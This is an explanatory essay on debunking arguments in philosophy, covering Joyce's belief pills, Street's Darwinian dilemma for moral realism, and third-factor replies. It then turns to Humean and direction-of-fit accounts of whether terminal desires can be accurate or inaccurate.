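# Why learning a value's origin can undermine beliefs but not, on the usual view, desires or terminal preferences

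## What is a debunking argument, and what is a terminal preference?

A debunking argument is meant to show that a mental state, usually a belief, loses its rational standing once the person who has it learns how it came about. Philosophers have used such arguments against religious faith, political convictions and, especially in the last twenty years, moral judgements. Many of them think that terminal preferences, which are desires for something for its own sake, cannot be criticised in this way because a desire cannot be false.

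The best-known illustration comes from a passage in the philosopher Richard Joyce's *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), which Sinclair quotes in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*. In Joyce's thought experiment, one pill makes whoever swallows it believe that Napoleon won at Waterloo, and another makes them believe that he lost. You have gone through life believing that he lost, and then you discover that someone once slipped you the second pill. Joyce thinks this discovery should obviously shake your belief, and it is hard to disagree, because the pill would have made you believe that Napoleon lost whether or not he did.

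Now suppose a different pill makes people like the taste of coriander. Someone gave it to you when you were small, and you have put coriander on your soup ever since. Learning this might annoy or amuse you, but you would seem to have nothing to correct. The soup tastes as it did yesterday, and the pill didn't cause you to get any fact about coriander wrong. It seems you could keep ordering the soup without making the mistake of someone who keeps believing in Napoleon's defeat purely because of the other pill.

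(Coriander is a friendly case for that verdict. Schechter, in *Etiological Debunking Beyond Belief*, thinks that learning the origin of a desire can count against it, and reports that the example people resisted most was one about musical taste. Replace the coriander with a sudden wish to dance like a chicken, which you then trace to a hypnotist at a party, and the intuition is a good deal less steady.)

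### The form of the argument

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general pattern, with S for a person, p for a proposition and X for a process:

- *Causal premise.* X explains S's belief that p.
- *Epistemic premise.* X is an off-track process.
- *Conclusion.* S's belief that p is unjustified.

Kahane calls a process "off-track" if it does not track the truth of the beliefs it produces. His simplest example is a person who flips a coin to decide whether to believe something. But an off-track process need not be random, and most are quite regular. Kahane describes a doting mother who finds whatever her son does admirable, and who would have found the opposite admirable if he had done that instead. Her belief is predictable, but it has no connection with her son's merits.

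The causal premise requires that an off-track process explain the belief with no truth-tracking process playing a part. It isn't enough that some of the belief's causes have nothing to do with its truth, because that holds for every belief. Kahane remarks that if Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity, but this is no reason to doubt the theory. In Schechter's example, he felt hungry, looked in the fridge, and found that the bulb had gone. His hunger had nothing to do with the bulb, but it led him to look, and looking is a good way to find out whether a bulb works.

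That condition can stop being met. If someone took the Waterloo pill at ten and read three good histories of the campaign at thirty, the pill is no longer why they believe in the defeat. Kahane calls this post hoc justification. He distinguishes it from post hoc rationalization, where whatever produced the belief also produced the case for it. If the pill had also made them find every pro-defeat historian convincing, the three histories would not justify their belief.

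Kahane leaves the notion of tracking in the epistemic premise at an intuitive level, and it is hard to make precise. Sinclair finds rough agreement in the literature on a minimal reading, on which a process is off track if we can explain the belief without invoking or assuming its truth. But this cannot be enough to make a belief unjustified. Tomorrow's sunrise plays no role in explaining why anyone believes today that the sun will rise, yet that belief is justified. A stronger reading requires sensitivity: if p were false, the person would not believe it. The pill fails this test, since you would have believed in the defeat even if Napoleon had won. However, sensitivity is too strong as a general condition on justification, because any false belief is insensitive (it is false, and the person holds it anyway), yet some false beliefs are justified. The pill is off track on both readings, so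 the Waterloo case does not depend on which one is right, though less artificial cases might.

Joyce also has a second version of the pill, for origins that supply a way of thinking rather than a particular belief. This pill gives you the concept of Napoleon, and random triggers in your surroundings then determine what you believe about him. Sinclair reports that Joyce considers the resulting beliefs undermined just as much. The second version matters to Joyce because, on his account, evolution gave humans the capacity to make moral judgements, while other causes partly determine the content of particular judgements.

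Finally, the argument depends on what the believer *learns*. Kahane notes that on some theories of justification, your belief about Waterloo was justified until you learned about the pill, but on any plausible theory you can't justifiably keep it afterward. Schechter adds that misleading information has the same effect. If a usually reliable friend mistakenly tells you that a pill caused your belief, you still have reason to stop trusting the belief, even though nothing was wrong with its origin.

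### Unjustified, which is different from false

The belief in the example, that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, is true and stays true after you find out about the pill. Joyce says the discovery "doesn't show that your belief is false", although it puts the belief "on the dubious list".

The discovery gives no support to the opposite view either. Suppose two people disagree about who won because each swallowed a different pill, and then both learn this. Both lose whatever justification they had for their opinions, and they need historical evidence to settle the question. Kahane makes the point more generally that debunking is purely negative, that it can undermine both sides of a dispute, and that at most it raises the standing of not-p relative to p.

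In epistemology, a defeater removes or weakens a person's justification for a belief. John Pollock distinguished two types. On McGrath's gloss, a rebutting defeater counts against the proposition itself, while an undercutting defeater (Kahane calls it "undermining") counts against the connection between the proposition and the ground for believing it. A cache of authentic dispatches describing a French victory would rebut your belief about Waterloo, whereas learning about the pill undermines it. Kelp, in *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat*, gives the example of a surface that looks red to you, and you then learn that a red light is shining on it. The surface may still be red, but you have learned that your eyes cannot tell red from white in that light.

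This distinction makes it easier to answer the most common complaint about debunking, that it commits the genetic fallacy. John Searle, quoted in Königs's *Problems for Moral Debunkers* (2022), describes the fallacy as supposing that a claim's disreputable origin discredits the claim itself. Kahane gives the example of Karl Marx, who apparently suffered from hidradenitis suppurativa, an agonizing skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Someone has suggested that the disease was the source of his theory of alienation. Even if it was, it would be absurd to conclude that the theory is wrong. Marx gave reasons for the theory, and anyone who wants to reject it has to find the flaws in those reasons.

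A sound debunking argument differs from this fallacy in two ways. First, its conclusion is about the believer's justification and leaves open whether the claim is true. Second, it needs both of Kahane's premises, while the fallacy requires only an embarrassing cause. The skin disease may only have drawn Marx's attention to something he then had good grounds to believe, or he may have found the grounds afterwards. In either case, the causal premise is false.

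But this defence works only as far as a person has reasons to offer. Some beliefs rest on other beliefs, but Kahane says the reasons eventually run out. In questions of value this happens early. Most people asked why pain is bad in itself can say little more than that it seems bad to them. If a belief's only support is that it seems right, and someone traces that impression to an off-track process, the belief has no support left. Debunking therefore matters most for a person's most basic convictions.

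### Beliefs, desires and values

To believe something is to take it to be true, as when Nora believes that there is tea in the cupboard. An instrumental desire is a desire for something as a means to something else one wants, as when Nora wants to catch the 8.15 because it will get her to work on time. An ultimate desire is a desire for something for its own sake, as when Nora wants her daughter's life to go well. Ultimate desires are also called "terminal preferences", "terminal values" or "final goals".

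A desire can be partly instrumental and partly terminal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well partly for the child's own sake and partly because he would otherwise lose sleep. Only the part that is not a means to anything matters for debunking. Instrumental desires are uncontroversially open to criticism, since each depends on a belief about what leads to what. If you ate coriander only because you thought it was good for the heart, and a pill had given you that belief, you would lose your reason for eating it once you gave up the belief. The original coriander pill example involves no such belief to attack.

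The word "value" can refer to a belief, a desire, or both. Someone who values honesty may believe that honesty is good, want people to be honest, or both. Realists and antirealists disagree about whether there is anything for the belief to be right about. Moral realism, as the term is used here, holds that some moral or evaluative truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes, so cruelty would be bad even if everybody approved of it. Antirealism covers every view that denies this. Joyce (2007), in *Moral anti-realism*, lists noncognitivism (moral judgements are not the sort of thing that can be true), error theory (our moral views are systematically false) and non-objectivism (there are moral facts, but they depend on minds).

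The philosopher Sharon Street's evolutionary argument applies to evaluative beliefs as realists understand them. She holds that natural selection shaped those beliefs without regard to any independent truth about value. Whether a similar argument could undermine a person's ultimate desires is a separate question.

### The contrast as an argument

The usual answer is that nothing similar could. Beddor, in *Noncognitivism and Epistemic Evaluations*, sets out the thought with a plain case, the desire to quench one's thirst. One might call this desire rational or irrational, but only in the practical sense in which it is rational to do what serves one well. It would be a category mistake to call the desire an item of knowledge. You can know *that* you want a drink, but the want is not something you know. Written out in steps, the reasoning from there to the immunity of ultimate desires goes like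 this:

1. Debunking works by showing that a state arose from a process insensitive to the state's accuracy.
2. So debunking can reach only states that have accuracy conditions, which is to say, states that represent the world correctly or incorrectly.
3. Ultimate desires have no accuracy conditions.
4. So debunking cannot reach ultimate desires.

An ultimate desire has a satisfaction condition, and Nora's is met if her daughter's life goes well. If her daughter's life goes badly, a belief that she was thriving would be mistaken, but Nora's desire for her to thrive would not be. Philosophers often call this a difference in "direction of fit", meaning that beliefs should match the world, whereas desires are satisfied when the world matches them. Schechter associates the conclusion with broadly Humean views of desire, after David Hume, on which ultimate desires cannot in themselves be rational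 or irrational.

The example of a headache makes the second step plausible. Schechter observes that learning your headache has a peculiar cause does nothing to debunk it, because the headache was never something that could be rational. The second step makes accuracy conditions necessary for debunking, but not sufficient. A hallucination is inaccurate, but Schechter doubts that learning a drug caused it makes *having* the experience any less rational. The belief you based on the experience does become less rational.

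The conclusion is more surprising than it looks from the coriander example. If debunking works best against states a person has no further reasons for, then ultimate desires should be the most vulnerable of all, since by definition they don't rest on any further desire. The Humean has to reply that ultimate desires differ in kind from basic convictions, and that being equally basic doesn't make them equally vulnerable. This reply depends entirely on the third step.

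Some people dispute the third step. Philosophers such as Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie hold that to desire something is for it to appear good to you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this kind of appearance to someone's looking like Mikhail Gorbachev, which is a more complex perception than seeing white light but is still not a belief. Appearances can be wrong, so if desires are appearances of this kind, even ultimate desires can be accurate or inaccurate.

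The first step faces a different kind of criticism. Sinclair's difficulties with "off-track" show how hard it is to specify which kind of insensitivity undermines a belief. Srinivasan, in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, treats undermining epistemic standing as only one way to make sense of critical genealogies. If origins can discredit a state in some other way, the second step no longer follows from the first, because the word "only" in the second step assumes that the first covers every way debunking works.

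The second step has also been challenged directly, partly by Joyce himself. Joyce, who invented the Napoleon pill example, discusses in *Irrealism and the Genealogy of Morals* (2013) how a debunking strategy could succeed even if noncognitivism were true. Schechter proposes replacing accuracy with the broader notion of fittingness. Fear, for example, is fitting only if its object is dangerous, so a fear of lizards that you trace to a pill looks debunkable even though it is not a belief. This leaves open whether ultimate desires also have fittingness conditions. Schechter is sympathetic to the idea and suggests some candidates, such as that the desire be authentically one's own, but he does not commit himself to any of them.

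## Why does an evolutionary origin threaten moral beliefs if realism is true?

The argument that desires escape debunking assumes that beliefs do not. That is easy to accept for a belief about Waterloo that came from a pill. It is harder to accept for moral beliefs, because everyone's most basic convictions come from some mixture of ancestry and upbringing, and there is no archive to check them against. Street (2006) makes the best-known attempt to show that such an origin is a problem in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, though she argues that it is a problem only for realists.

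Street specifies the sense in which realists take evaluative facts to be independent of our attitudes. Realists claim that, given what Hitler valued, he was morally depraved whatever anyone, including Hitler, thinks about it. His depravity still depended on his attitudes in one way, because he would not have been depraved if he had valued peace and human rights.

### What selection shaped

The argument starts from the premise that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people judge to be valuable. Creatures that saw danger as a reason to do something, or kinship as a reason for harm, would run off cliffs or attack their own young, and so leave few descendants. We should therefore expect people to judge that survival is worth pursuing, that their own children have a greater claim on them than strangers do, and that they have reason to help those who help them. These are among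 the most widespread judgements across times and cultures. Street says that if the reverse judgements had predominated, such as that someone's having treated you well is a reason to harm them, that would have been powerful evidence against her premise.

Street proposes that selection acted on "basic evaluative tendencies", unreflective pulls like the one a bird might have towards feeding its chicks. A belief like "one ought to help those who help you" is not itself inherited. Reflective judgement came later, with language, and people can disown a tendency when they think about it. Her argument therefore requires only that selection influenced judgements indirectly. If the tendencies had been very different, the judgements would have been different too, in loosely corresponding ways. For example, if humans had evolved more like lions, males would often feel called upon to kill other males'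 offspring, and the mothers would not hold it against them. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative and states the whole argument conditionally.

(What selection shaped first, on this picture, is closer to a desire than to a belief. But the dilemma is about the judgements that grew out of those pulls.)

### The dilemma

Street then asks the realist what relation there is between these selective pressures and the independent truths about value.

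Suppose the realist answers that selection's influence on our values has no relation to the evaluative truths. Then forming values under that influence is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine your course. You might arrive, but Street thinks it would take extraordinary luck, because the number of logically possible evaluative judgements is huge. The realist would have to conclude that most of our evaluative judgements are probably off track, which Street considers far-fetched.

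A realist might reply that people can correct selection's influence by reflecting on their values. Street answers that such reflection always means assessing some evaluative judgements in the light of others, so if selection contaminated all the initial judgements, it also contaminated the ones used to assess the rest. This answer requires the contamination to be thorough, because if even a few of the initial judgements had a better source, people could use them to correct the others.

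If the realist says that evolutionary pressures and evaluative truths are related, the obvious explanation is that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp those truths. Street calls this the tracking account, and quotes Derek Parfit's suggestion that humans may have been selected for responding to reasons as cheetahs were for speed. She treats it as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a rival, the adaptive link account, which holds that evaluative judgements helped our ancestors by linking circumstances to useful responses, much as a reflex links a hot surface to the withdrawal of a hand. People who judged that they should care for their children tended to care for them, and so left more offspring. This explanation doesn't depend on whether the judgement was true.

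She thinks the adaptive link account is clearly the better explanation. It assumes less, since it doesn't need independent evaluative truths. It also explains the mechanism more clearly. Noticing a fire or a predator helps a creature because fires burn and predators eat, but grasping a truth isn't always useful. Most animals would gain nothing from detecting the lowest-frequency electromagnetic waves, and the organs needed to do so would use energy. Non-naturalist realists believe in moral truths that have no causal powers, so it is hard to see what an ancestor would have gained by detecting them.

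The adaptive link account also explains more than the tracking account. Humans have a deep tendency to treat members of an out-group worse, which makes sense if the tendency directed help towards relatives and likely reciprocators. A tracking theorist who thinks the tendency is mistaken cannot explain it as tracking the truth. No culture regards an object's being purple as a reason to scream at it, and pointing out that this belief would be false does little to explain why.

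Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the tracking relation fail, though he concedes that most people have found the relation implausible. Other realists have tried to make tracking less mysterious by identifying moral facts with natural facts, which creatures can perceive. Street asks how these naturalists find out which natural facts are the moral ones. Philosophers such as Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink would work it out partly from our existing moral judgements, which selection has influenced. The dilemma then arises again for beliefs about these identities, and an ability to track such esoteric facts would have been even less useful to our ancestors.

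A realist could also say that moral insight is a by-product, like the ability to do astrophysics, which nobody thinks selection favoured directly. Street replies that such a specialised ability is no more likely to be a pure by-product than the human eye. If it grew out of some simpler ability to grasp evaluative truths, the realist still has to explain that ability.

### Joyce and Street draw different conclusions

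Joyce, whose Napoleon pills served as the model for debunking, argues from premises similar to Street's that moral beliefs are unjustified, whereas Street concludes that realism is false. Schechter notes this contrast and finds Street's version interesting because it undermines realism, a view about the status of our first-order moral beliefs, but not the beliefs themselves.

Joyce and Street both think three claims are hard to hold together: selection shaped our moral beliefs without regard to independent moral truths; moral truths, if there are any, are independent of our attitudes; and our moral beliefs are mostly justified. Joyce gives up the last claim. Street finds that intolerable and gives up the independence of moral truth. Logic alone can't settle who is right, and a person's choice will depend on which claim they were least sure of to begin with. Someone who follows Joyce loses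 their justification for believing that cruelty is wrong, whereas someone who follows Street can go on believing it and change their mind about what makes it true.

### Working the probability

A small calculation shows what it would mean for a moral belief to be insensitive to the truth. Let p be the claim that parents have special obligations to their children, and suppose you believe it. Your believing it is evidence for p only if you would be more likely to believe it were p true than were p false. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' theorem says how to use it:

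odds on p after counting your belief as evidence = likelihood ratio × odds on p before

Suppose selection would have led you to believe p with probability 0.9 whether or not p is true. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.9, or 1, so if p was 50% likely before you counted your own conviction as evidence, it is still 50% likely afterwards. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* gives the biological reason for setting the two probabilities equal. A creature that believes it should care for its offspring or return favours will be more strongly motivated to do so, and it gets the reproductive benefit whether or not the belief is true.

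Suppose that before you read any biology, you thought you would be convinced of p with probability 0.9 if p were true but only 0.1 if p were false. That ratio of 9 would have raised your confidence in p from 50% to 90%. Learning that the ratio is really 1 returns your confidence to 50%, not to 10%, because you have lost support for p without gaining evidence against it.

Beliefs can also track the truth partially. Suppose you would believe p with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. The ratio is 3, so your believing p triples the odds that it is true, which raises a probability of 50% to 75%, or 20% to about 43%. The belief regains some evidential value, even though a fair number of people in your position would hold it falsely. A second, independent source with the same ratio would bring the combined ratio to 9, raising the original 50% to 90%. Street's complaint about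 reflection is, in effect, that it is not an independent source.

Many realists hold that basic moral truths could not have been otherwise, so "if p were false" cannot describe a way the world might have gone. The probabilities must instead express what we should expect given our uncertainty about which moral claims are true. A ratio of 1 also doesn't determine the starting odds. Joyce's conclusion requires only that our moral judgements lose their support, but Street's conclusion that most of them are *probably false* also requires low starting odds, which she gets from the huge number of possible value judgements.

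### Third-factor replies

Street seems wrong to say that a realist who accepts any relation between selection and moral truth must accept the tracking account. Two things can be related through a third without either tracking the other, as when two clocks agree because someone set both by the same signal. Several realists have looked for a third factor that could relate selection and moral truth in this way.

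Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, accepts that realists must explain how we have access to normative truths. His explanation assumes that survival, or whatever else evolution "aims" at, is at least somewhat good. Selection pushed our ancestors towards valuing what promotes survival. If survival is good, what promotes it will tend to be good too, so these value judgements will tend to be true even though their truth didn't cause anything.

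In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune uses pleasure and pain instead. Selection made humans enjoy nourishing food, sex, social standing and the welfare of their children, and we came to value these things largely through enjoying them. If pleasure is usually good for the person who has it, then these things are usually good, because they are pleasant. Evolution made them pleasant, but on this view it is an independent fact that pleasantness is good. Skarsaune thinks tendencies that don't work through pleasure and pain, such as the tendency to look down on out-groups, have a weaker hold on our considered beliefs, since most people he knows reject that one.

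He does not ask Street to accept that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If this is false, he says, then so are many ordinary beliefs, such as the belief that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin. Many or most of our evaluative beliefs would then be false, and a theory that implies this would not be mistaken.

Erik Wielenberg proposes a different third factor, a set of cognitive faculties. *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, a critical summary from Moral Apologetics, explains that certain evolved faculties, such as reason, are supposed to guarantee that a creature has rights, if there are any rights at all. A creature that can believe it has rights presumably has those faculties, so its belief would be true if rights exist.

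Street anticipated the appeal to pain. She asks whether a sensation counts as pain only if the sufferer unreflectively wants to be rid of it. If so, the badness of pain depends on an attitude, which doesn't help the realist. If not, someone could thoroughly enjoy their pain, and the claim that it would still be bad for them loses its appeal. Skarsaune replies that this treats simple dislike of a sensation as an evaluative attitude. He says realists such as Parfit and Thomas Nagel meant that value is independent of our beliefs and judgements about it, not of simple likes and dislikes. He seems to be right about this, in which case Street's argument about pain doesn't apply to their view.

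A more general reply, which is harder to rebut, is that third-factor accounts assume what is in question. Selection would have led us to believe that survival is good and pain is bad whether or not those beliefs were true. *Moral Lottery* (2011) quotes Street's comparison with a woman whose only reason for thinking she has won a lottery is that she entered it. Similarly, Darwin speculated that if people had evolved under the conditions of hive-bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A philosopher among them could assume that killing brothers is good, observe that selection had led her to believe it, and conclude that selection had led her to a true belief. In the calculation, a third-factor account leaves the likelihood ratio for "survival is good" at 1. It shows that if this one belief is true, many others are likely to be true too.

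### Can there be evidence of error if we assume nothing?

In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova agrees that it is suspicious to simply insist that our moral beliefs are true and count ourselves lucky. But she argues that debunkers cannot ban moral assumptions without hurting their own case, and she distinguishes two principles they might rely on.

The more demanding principle is that you may keep a belief only if you have good reason, independent of whatever is in question, to think it true. Perceptual beliefs fail this test. You can check your eyes against your ears, but if you set aside everything you learned through the senses, you have nothing left to check them with. You also can't appeal to the theory of evolution, since the evidence for it came through the senses. The principle therefore leads to scepticism about everything, with or without any premise about evolution.

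The milder principle is that you must give up a belief if you have good reason to think it *mistaken*. Under this principle the biology could matter, but only if the debunker shows that the moral truths differ from the beliefs that were adaptive. Vavova thinks they do differ, and asks how we know it. One reason is that suspicion of people who look different may have been adaptive, while racial discrimination is wrong, but this reason includes a moral belief. If we set aside every moral belief, morality could be about anything, including exactly what selection favoured, so we have no idea how likely we are to be wrong. If we allow some moral beliefs, the realist can assume that pain is bad, which is where the third-factor account starts.

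She concludes that a debunking argument gets weaker as it gets more ambitious. Her example of one that could work comes from hiring. Studies have found that people preferred candidates with stereotypically white names over candidates with stereotypically black names when the CVs were otherwise identical. We can recognise this as an error because we still have our other beliefs, including the belief that a name has no bearing on how well someone will do the job.

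Debunkers can answer by appealing to "calibrationism", roughly the view that your confidence in a judgement should match how reliable you would expect the judgement to be, leaving aside the reasoning that led you to it. Koon (2021) thinks their argument is fairly secure if we accept this view. It would justify setting the disputed moral beliefs aside. But it is less clear where the estimate of reliability would come from, which was Vavova's difficulty.

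Her objection is stronger against the claim that our moral beliefs are probably false than against the claim that they have lost their support. A likelihood ratio of 1 requires only the assumption that selection would have produced the belief whether or not it was true, so we don't need to assume which moral claims are true. The comparison with perception also gives some support to the debunking argument. If we can rely on science at all, the scientific account of why people believe there is a predator in front of them usually includes a predator, while the adaptive link account of why they believe in obligations to their children doesn't include any obligations.

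### The missing explanation

Schechter builds his reading of the dilemma around this kind of gap. Realists think that people are mostly reliable about morality, at least after enough reflection and discussion. This reliability is a striking fact, and it counts against a theory if the theory has to treat such a fact as an accident. Non-naturalist realism seems to have no satisfying explanation for it. That makes it harder to accept realism, confidence in our moral reliability and a scientific view of the world together, and Schechter presents the argument as resolving this tension by giving up realism.

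On this reading, evolution hardly matters. Street grants that her argument could have used any plausible causal history of our values, such as a cultural one. According to Schechter, a scientifically minded person already had reason to reject any explanation of our reliability that the evolutionary story rules out. The story makes vivid a worry that the realist should have had anyway, an effect Schechter calls "merely psychological".

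But Schechter thinks that learning a belief's origin can have other effects besides this one. Suppose an eminent astrobiologist has told you a lot about Europa, one of Jupiter's moons, and you later learn that she likes to play pranks on non-scientists. You had a good explanation of why your beliefs about Europa would be true, and now you no longer have it. Schechter concludes that information about origins debunks beliefs by helping to rule out explanations of how we could have come to have true ones. In the moral case, it is mainly the general scientific picture that rules out such explanations, since it leaves no room for, say, elementary normative particles that act on our brains.

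Third-factor replies seem stronger if the realist's task is to explain why our moral beliefs are reliable. We accept accounts of eyesight that rely on facts people discovered by looking. By the same standard, Enoch and Skarsaune may use a moral premise to explain why our other moral beliefs are reliable. This leaves less unexplained than Street claimed, but they still have no explanation of why we should be right about that premise.

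In *Good as Usual* (2025), Timothy Williamson maintains that normative statements often express mind-independent truths and that we know many of them. Clarke-Doane's *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026) discusses Williamson's reply to Street's criticism of the Cornell realists (naturalists such as Sturgeon and Brink), but its main objection is that even if Williamson is right, knowing the facts about what we ought to do does not settle what to do. If so, a realist could answer every debunker and still face the question of what to do.

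### What the argument needs

Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, includes in moral realism the claim that sincere moral judgements express beliefs. The dilemma requires both those beliefs and an independent truth that they could fail to match, which is why Kahane says that evolutionary debunking presupposes objectivism about value.

The same goes for the calculation, which compares how likely you would be to believe p if it were true with how likely you would be to believe it if it were false. Selection explains a bird's pull towards feeding its chicks at least as well as it explains a parent's belief in special obligations. But we can't assign the two probabilities for the pull unless the pull could be right or wrong about something.

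## Do desires have anything to be accurate about?

David Hume thought that no desire is right or wrong about anything. In *Of the will and direct passions*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he calls a passion, which for him includes desires, an "original existence", meaning that it isn't a copy of anything else. A belief is a kind of copy, so it can conflict with the truth by differing from its original. But Hume says that when he is angry, he no more refers to some other object than when he is thirsty, sick, or more than five feet tall, so his anger can't be accurate or inaccurate.

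Hume concludes that we can call a passion unreasonable in only two senses. It may rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, as when someone dreads a burglar who isn't there, or it may lead someone to choose means that won't achieve the end. In both cases, Hume says that the judgement is unreasonable, not the passion. If he longed for a piece of fruit because he thought it was delicious, the longing would stop once someone convinced him that it wasn't. If no false judgement is involved, he sees nothing contrary to reason even in preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger.

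However, Hume's comparison with height implies that anger isn't about anything, when people are usually angry with someone for something. A desire for rain is likewise about rain, and we couldn't say which desire it was without mentioning rain. Anyone who wants to keep Hume's conclusion therefore has to explain how a desire can represent rain without being wrong when there isn't any.

### Butter and margarine

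Most explanations start from a passage in section 32 of Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which Frost (2012) quotes in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. Suppose both lists say "butter" but the man has bought margarine. Even if the two lists are identical, the shopper's mistake is in what he did, while the detective's is in what he wrote. The detective should therefore correct his list by changing "butter" to "margarine", but it would be absurd for the shopper to fix his mistake that way.

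The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is now called a difference in "direction of fit". Philosophers usually compare beliefs to the detective's record and desires to the shopping list. Frost points out that Anscombe wrote about intentions and orders, and that later philosophers added desires. But desires differ from intentions. If someone intends to buy butter and comes home with margarine, something has gone wrong, even if the intention was fine, but if someone wants it to rain and it stays dry, there need not be any mistake. A desire is therefore even less like the detective's record than a shopping list is.

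Anscombe asks where the mistake lies if the mismatch between the shopping list and what the man buys *alone* constitutes a mistake, but a list can be wrong for other reasons. If there are already six packs of butter in the fridge and no bread in the house, "butter" was a bad thing to write, even if the man buys it. Hume could trace this fault to a false belief about the fridge. An ultimate desire can't go wrong in quite that way, since it isn't a means to anything, but the example doesn't show that it can't go wrong in some other way.

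### Should the world match our desires?

One way to define direction of fit is by what *ought* to match what. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, quote a version from Mark Platts, who does not endorse it, on which we should change our beliefs to fit the world but, "crudely", should change the world to fit our desires. On John Searle's similar formulation, the belief is at fault when it doesn't match the world, but when a desire doesn't match, the world is, so to speak, at fault.

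It sounds right that beliefs should change to fit the world, but it is hard to accept that the world should change to fit desires. Frost gives the example of someone who wants to commit a murder out of mere curiosity. There is no moral sense in which the world should change to fit that desire. If "should" refers instead to the person's reasons for action, Platts's version may imply that every desire gives the person who has it a decisive reason to satisfy it, which is far too strong.

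Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, defends a more careful normative account. Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes its definition of desire, which is roughly that a state is a desire that p if, when p is false, the state gives you a subjective reason to make p true. Other reasons can outweigh this one, so the would-be murderer would have some reason to kill but presumably much better reasons not to. It is still uncomfortable to grant him any reason at all.

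Sobel and Copp have a more basic objection. Suppose you should believe p only if p is the case, but can properly desire p even if it isn't. The obvious explanation is that beliefs can be true, while desires can only be satisfied. But direction of fit was supposed to explain that very difference. Sobel and Copp think that beliefs and desires are subject to different norms *because* they are different kinds of state, just as murder is wrong because of other facts about the killing.

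If they are right, the normative version can't be used to prove that desires have no accuracy conditions, because applying different rules to desires makes sense only if we already accept that they aren't the sort of thing that can be true.

### What a perception does to a belief

Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), describes what beliefs and desires tend to do rather than what they ought to do. When you have a perception with the content that not-p, a belief that p tends to disappear, but a desire that p tends to persist and disposes you to bring p about. For example, if you open the fridge and see no milk, you stop believing that there is milk in it, but you still want milk and may go out and buy some. Smith uses this account to defend the Humean view of motivation, on which no belief moves anyone to act without a separate desire (Law, *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*).

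Sobel and Copp offer several counterexamples. Fred sees enormous black clouds and agrees that it looks like rain, but he remains just as sure that it will not rain. Nicole grants that the problem of evil makes it appear that God doesn't exist, but she still believes in God. Jim will not let any appearance shake his conviction that 2 + 2 = 4. All three beliefs persist when, on Smith's account, they should tend to lapse.

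Sue has the opposite problem. She supports the 49ers, an American football team, until they start losing, and then she supports another team. While she supports them she really does want them to win, but this desire disappears in much the way a belief is supposed to. Smith suggests elsewhere that we can detect awkward desires by asking whether the person would buy a ticket in a lottery with the desired thing as the prize. Sobel and Copp reply that this test wouldn't help with Sue, because she wants her team to win a real contest, not to be given the victory as a prize.

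Frost adds the example of wanting a car to be red *now*. This desire tends to lapse once you see that the car isn't red, because you can no longer have what you wanted.

Smith could reply to some of these cases that a tendency can have exceptions, and that he said he was speaking roughly. Jim's case also seems weak, since it is hard to imagine what a perception that 2 + 2 is not 4 would be like. But Sobel and Copp also ask what kind of perception is supposed to remove the belief. If it is only an appearance, it often won't remove it. Experienced drivers who see what look like puddles on a hot road have no tendency to stop thinking that the road is dry. If the driver has to accept the appearance, then another belief removes the first one, and Smith has used the notion of belief to explain belief. *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010) similarly objects that Smith's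 perception "looks and functions like a belief".

Sobel and Copp consider two ways to fix the test. The first requires the person to treat the perception as evidence against p, but treating something as evidence already means having a belief about it. The second allows any kind of state with the content that not-p to drive out the original state. A settled contentment with never having seen Paris could then drive out the desire to see Paris, and the test would wrongly classify that desire as a belief.

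The circularity is a serious problem for defining belief and desire from scratch. It is less serious for asking whether desires can be inaccurate, since we can then take the notion of belief for granted. For this question, the trouble with Smith's account is that it concerns how long a state lasts rather than whether it is right. Fred's belief was false if it rains, however firmly he held it, but Sue's desire was not false when the 49ers lost, however quickly she dropped it. We can easily tell which of them made a mistake, although each has the disposition that Smith assigns to the other kind of state.

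Frost also notices that Smith's two lists of dispositions don't rule out a state that mixes belief and desire. Such a state would tend to lapse when the person perceives that not-p, as a belief does, and would also dispose the person to bring p about, as a desire does. Philosophers call such states "besires", though they may not exist.

### What people intend their beliefs and desires to do

Lloyd Humberstone (1992) looks for the difference in a person's intentions about their own attitudes. Frost sets out his proposal in two formulas, in which B stands for believing, W for wanting, and the stroke for "given that":

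- for a belief: Intend (not-Bp / not-p)
- for a desire: Intend (p / Wp)

If you believe the shop is open, you intend not to believe it if the shop is closed. But if you want the shop to be open, you intend for it to be open, given that you want it to be.

This account explains the stubborn believers rather well, though Sobel and Copp did not aim their examples at it. Fred may sincerely intend not to have false beliefs about the weather but be bad at carrying out the intention. The account explains Sue's case less well, because she can want the 49ers to win but can hardly intend it when the result isn't up to her.

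Frost objects that people can be alienated from their desires. Someone giving up smoking may badly want a cigarette while intending not to have one. Humberstone admits that "intend" is the wrong word for such cases, but Frost finds no better word in Humberstone's account. The account is also circular, because intentions belong with desires on the practical side of the division, and we would need to understand that side already. Gregory argues that Humberstone's analysis faces a problem similar to the standard one for Smith's.

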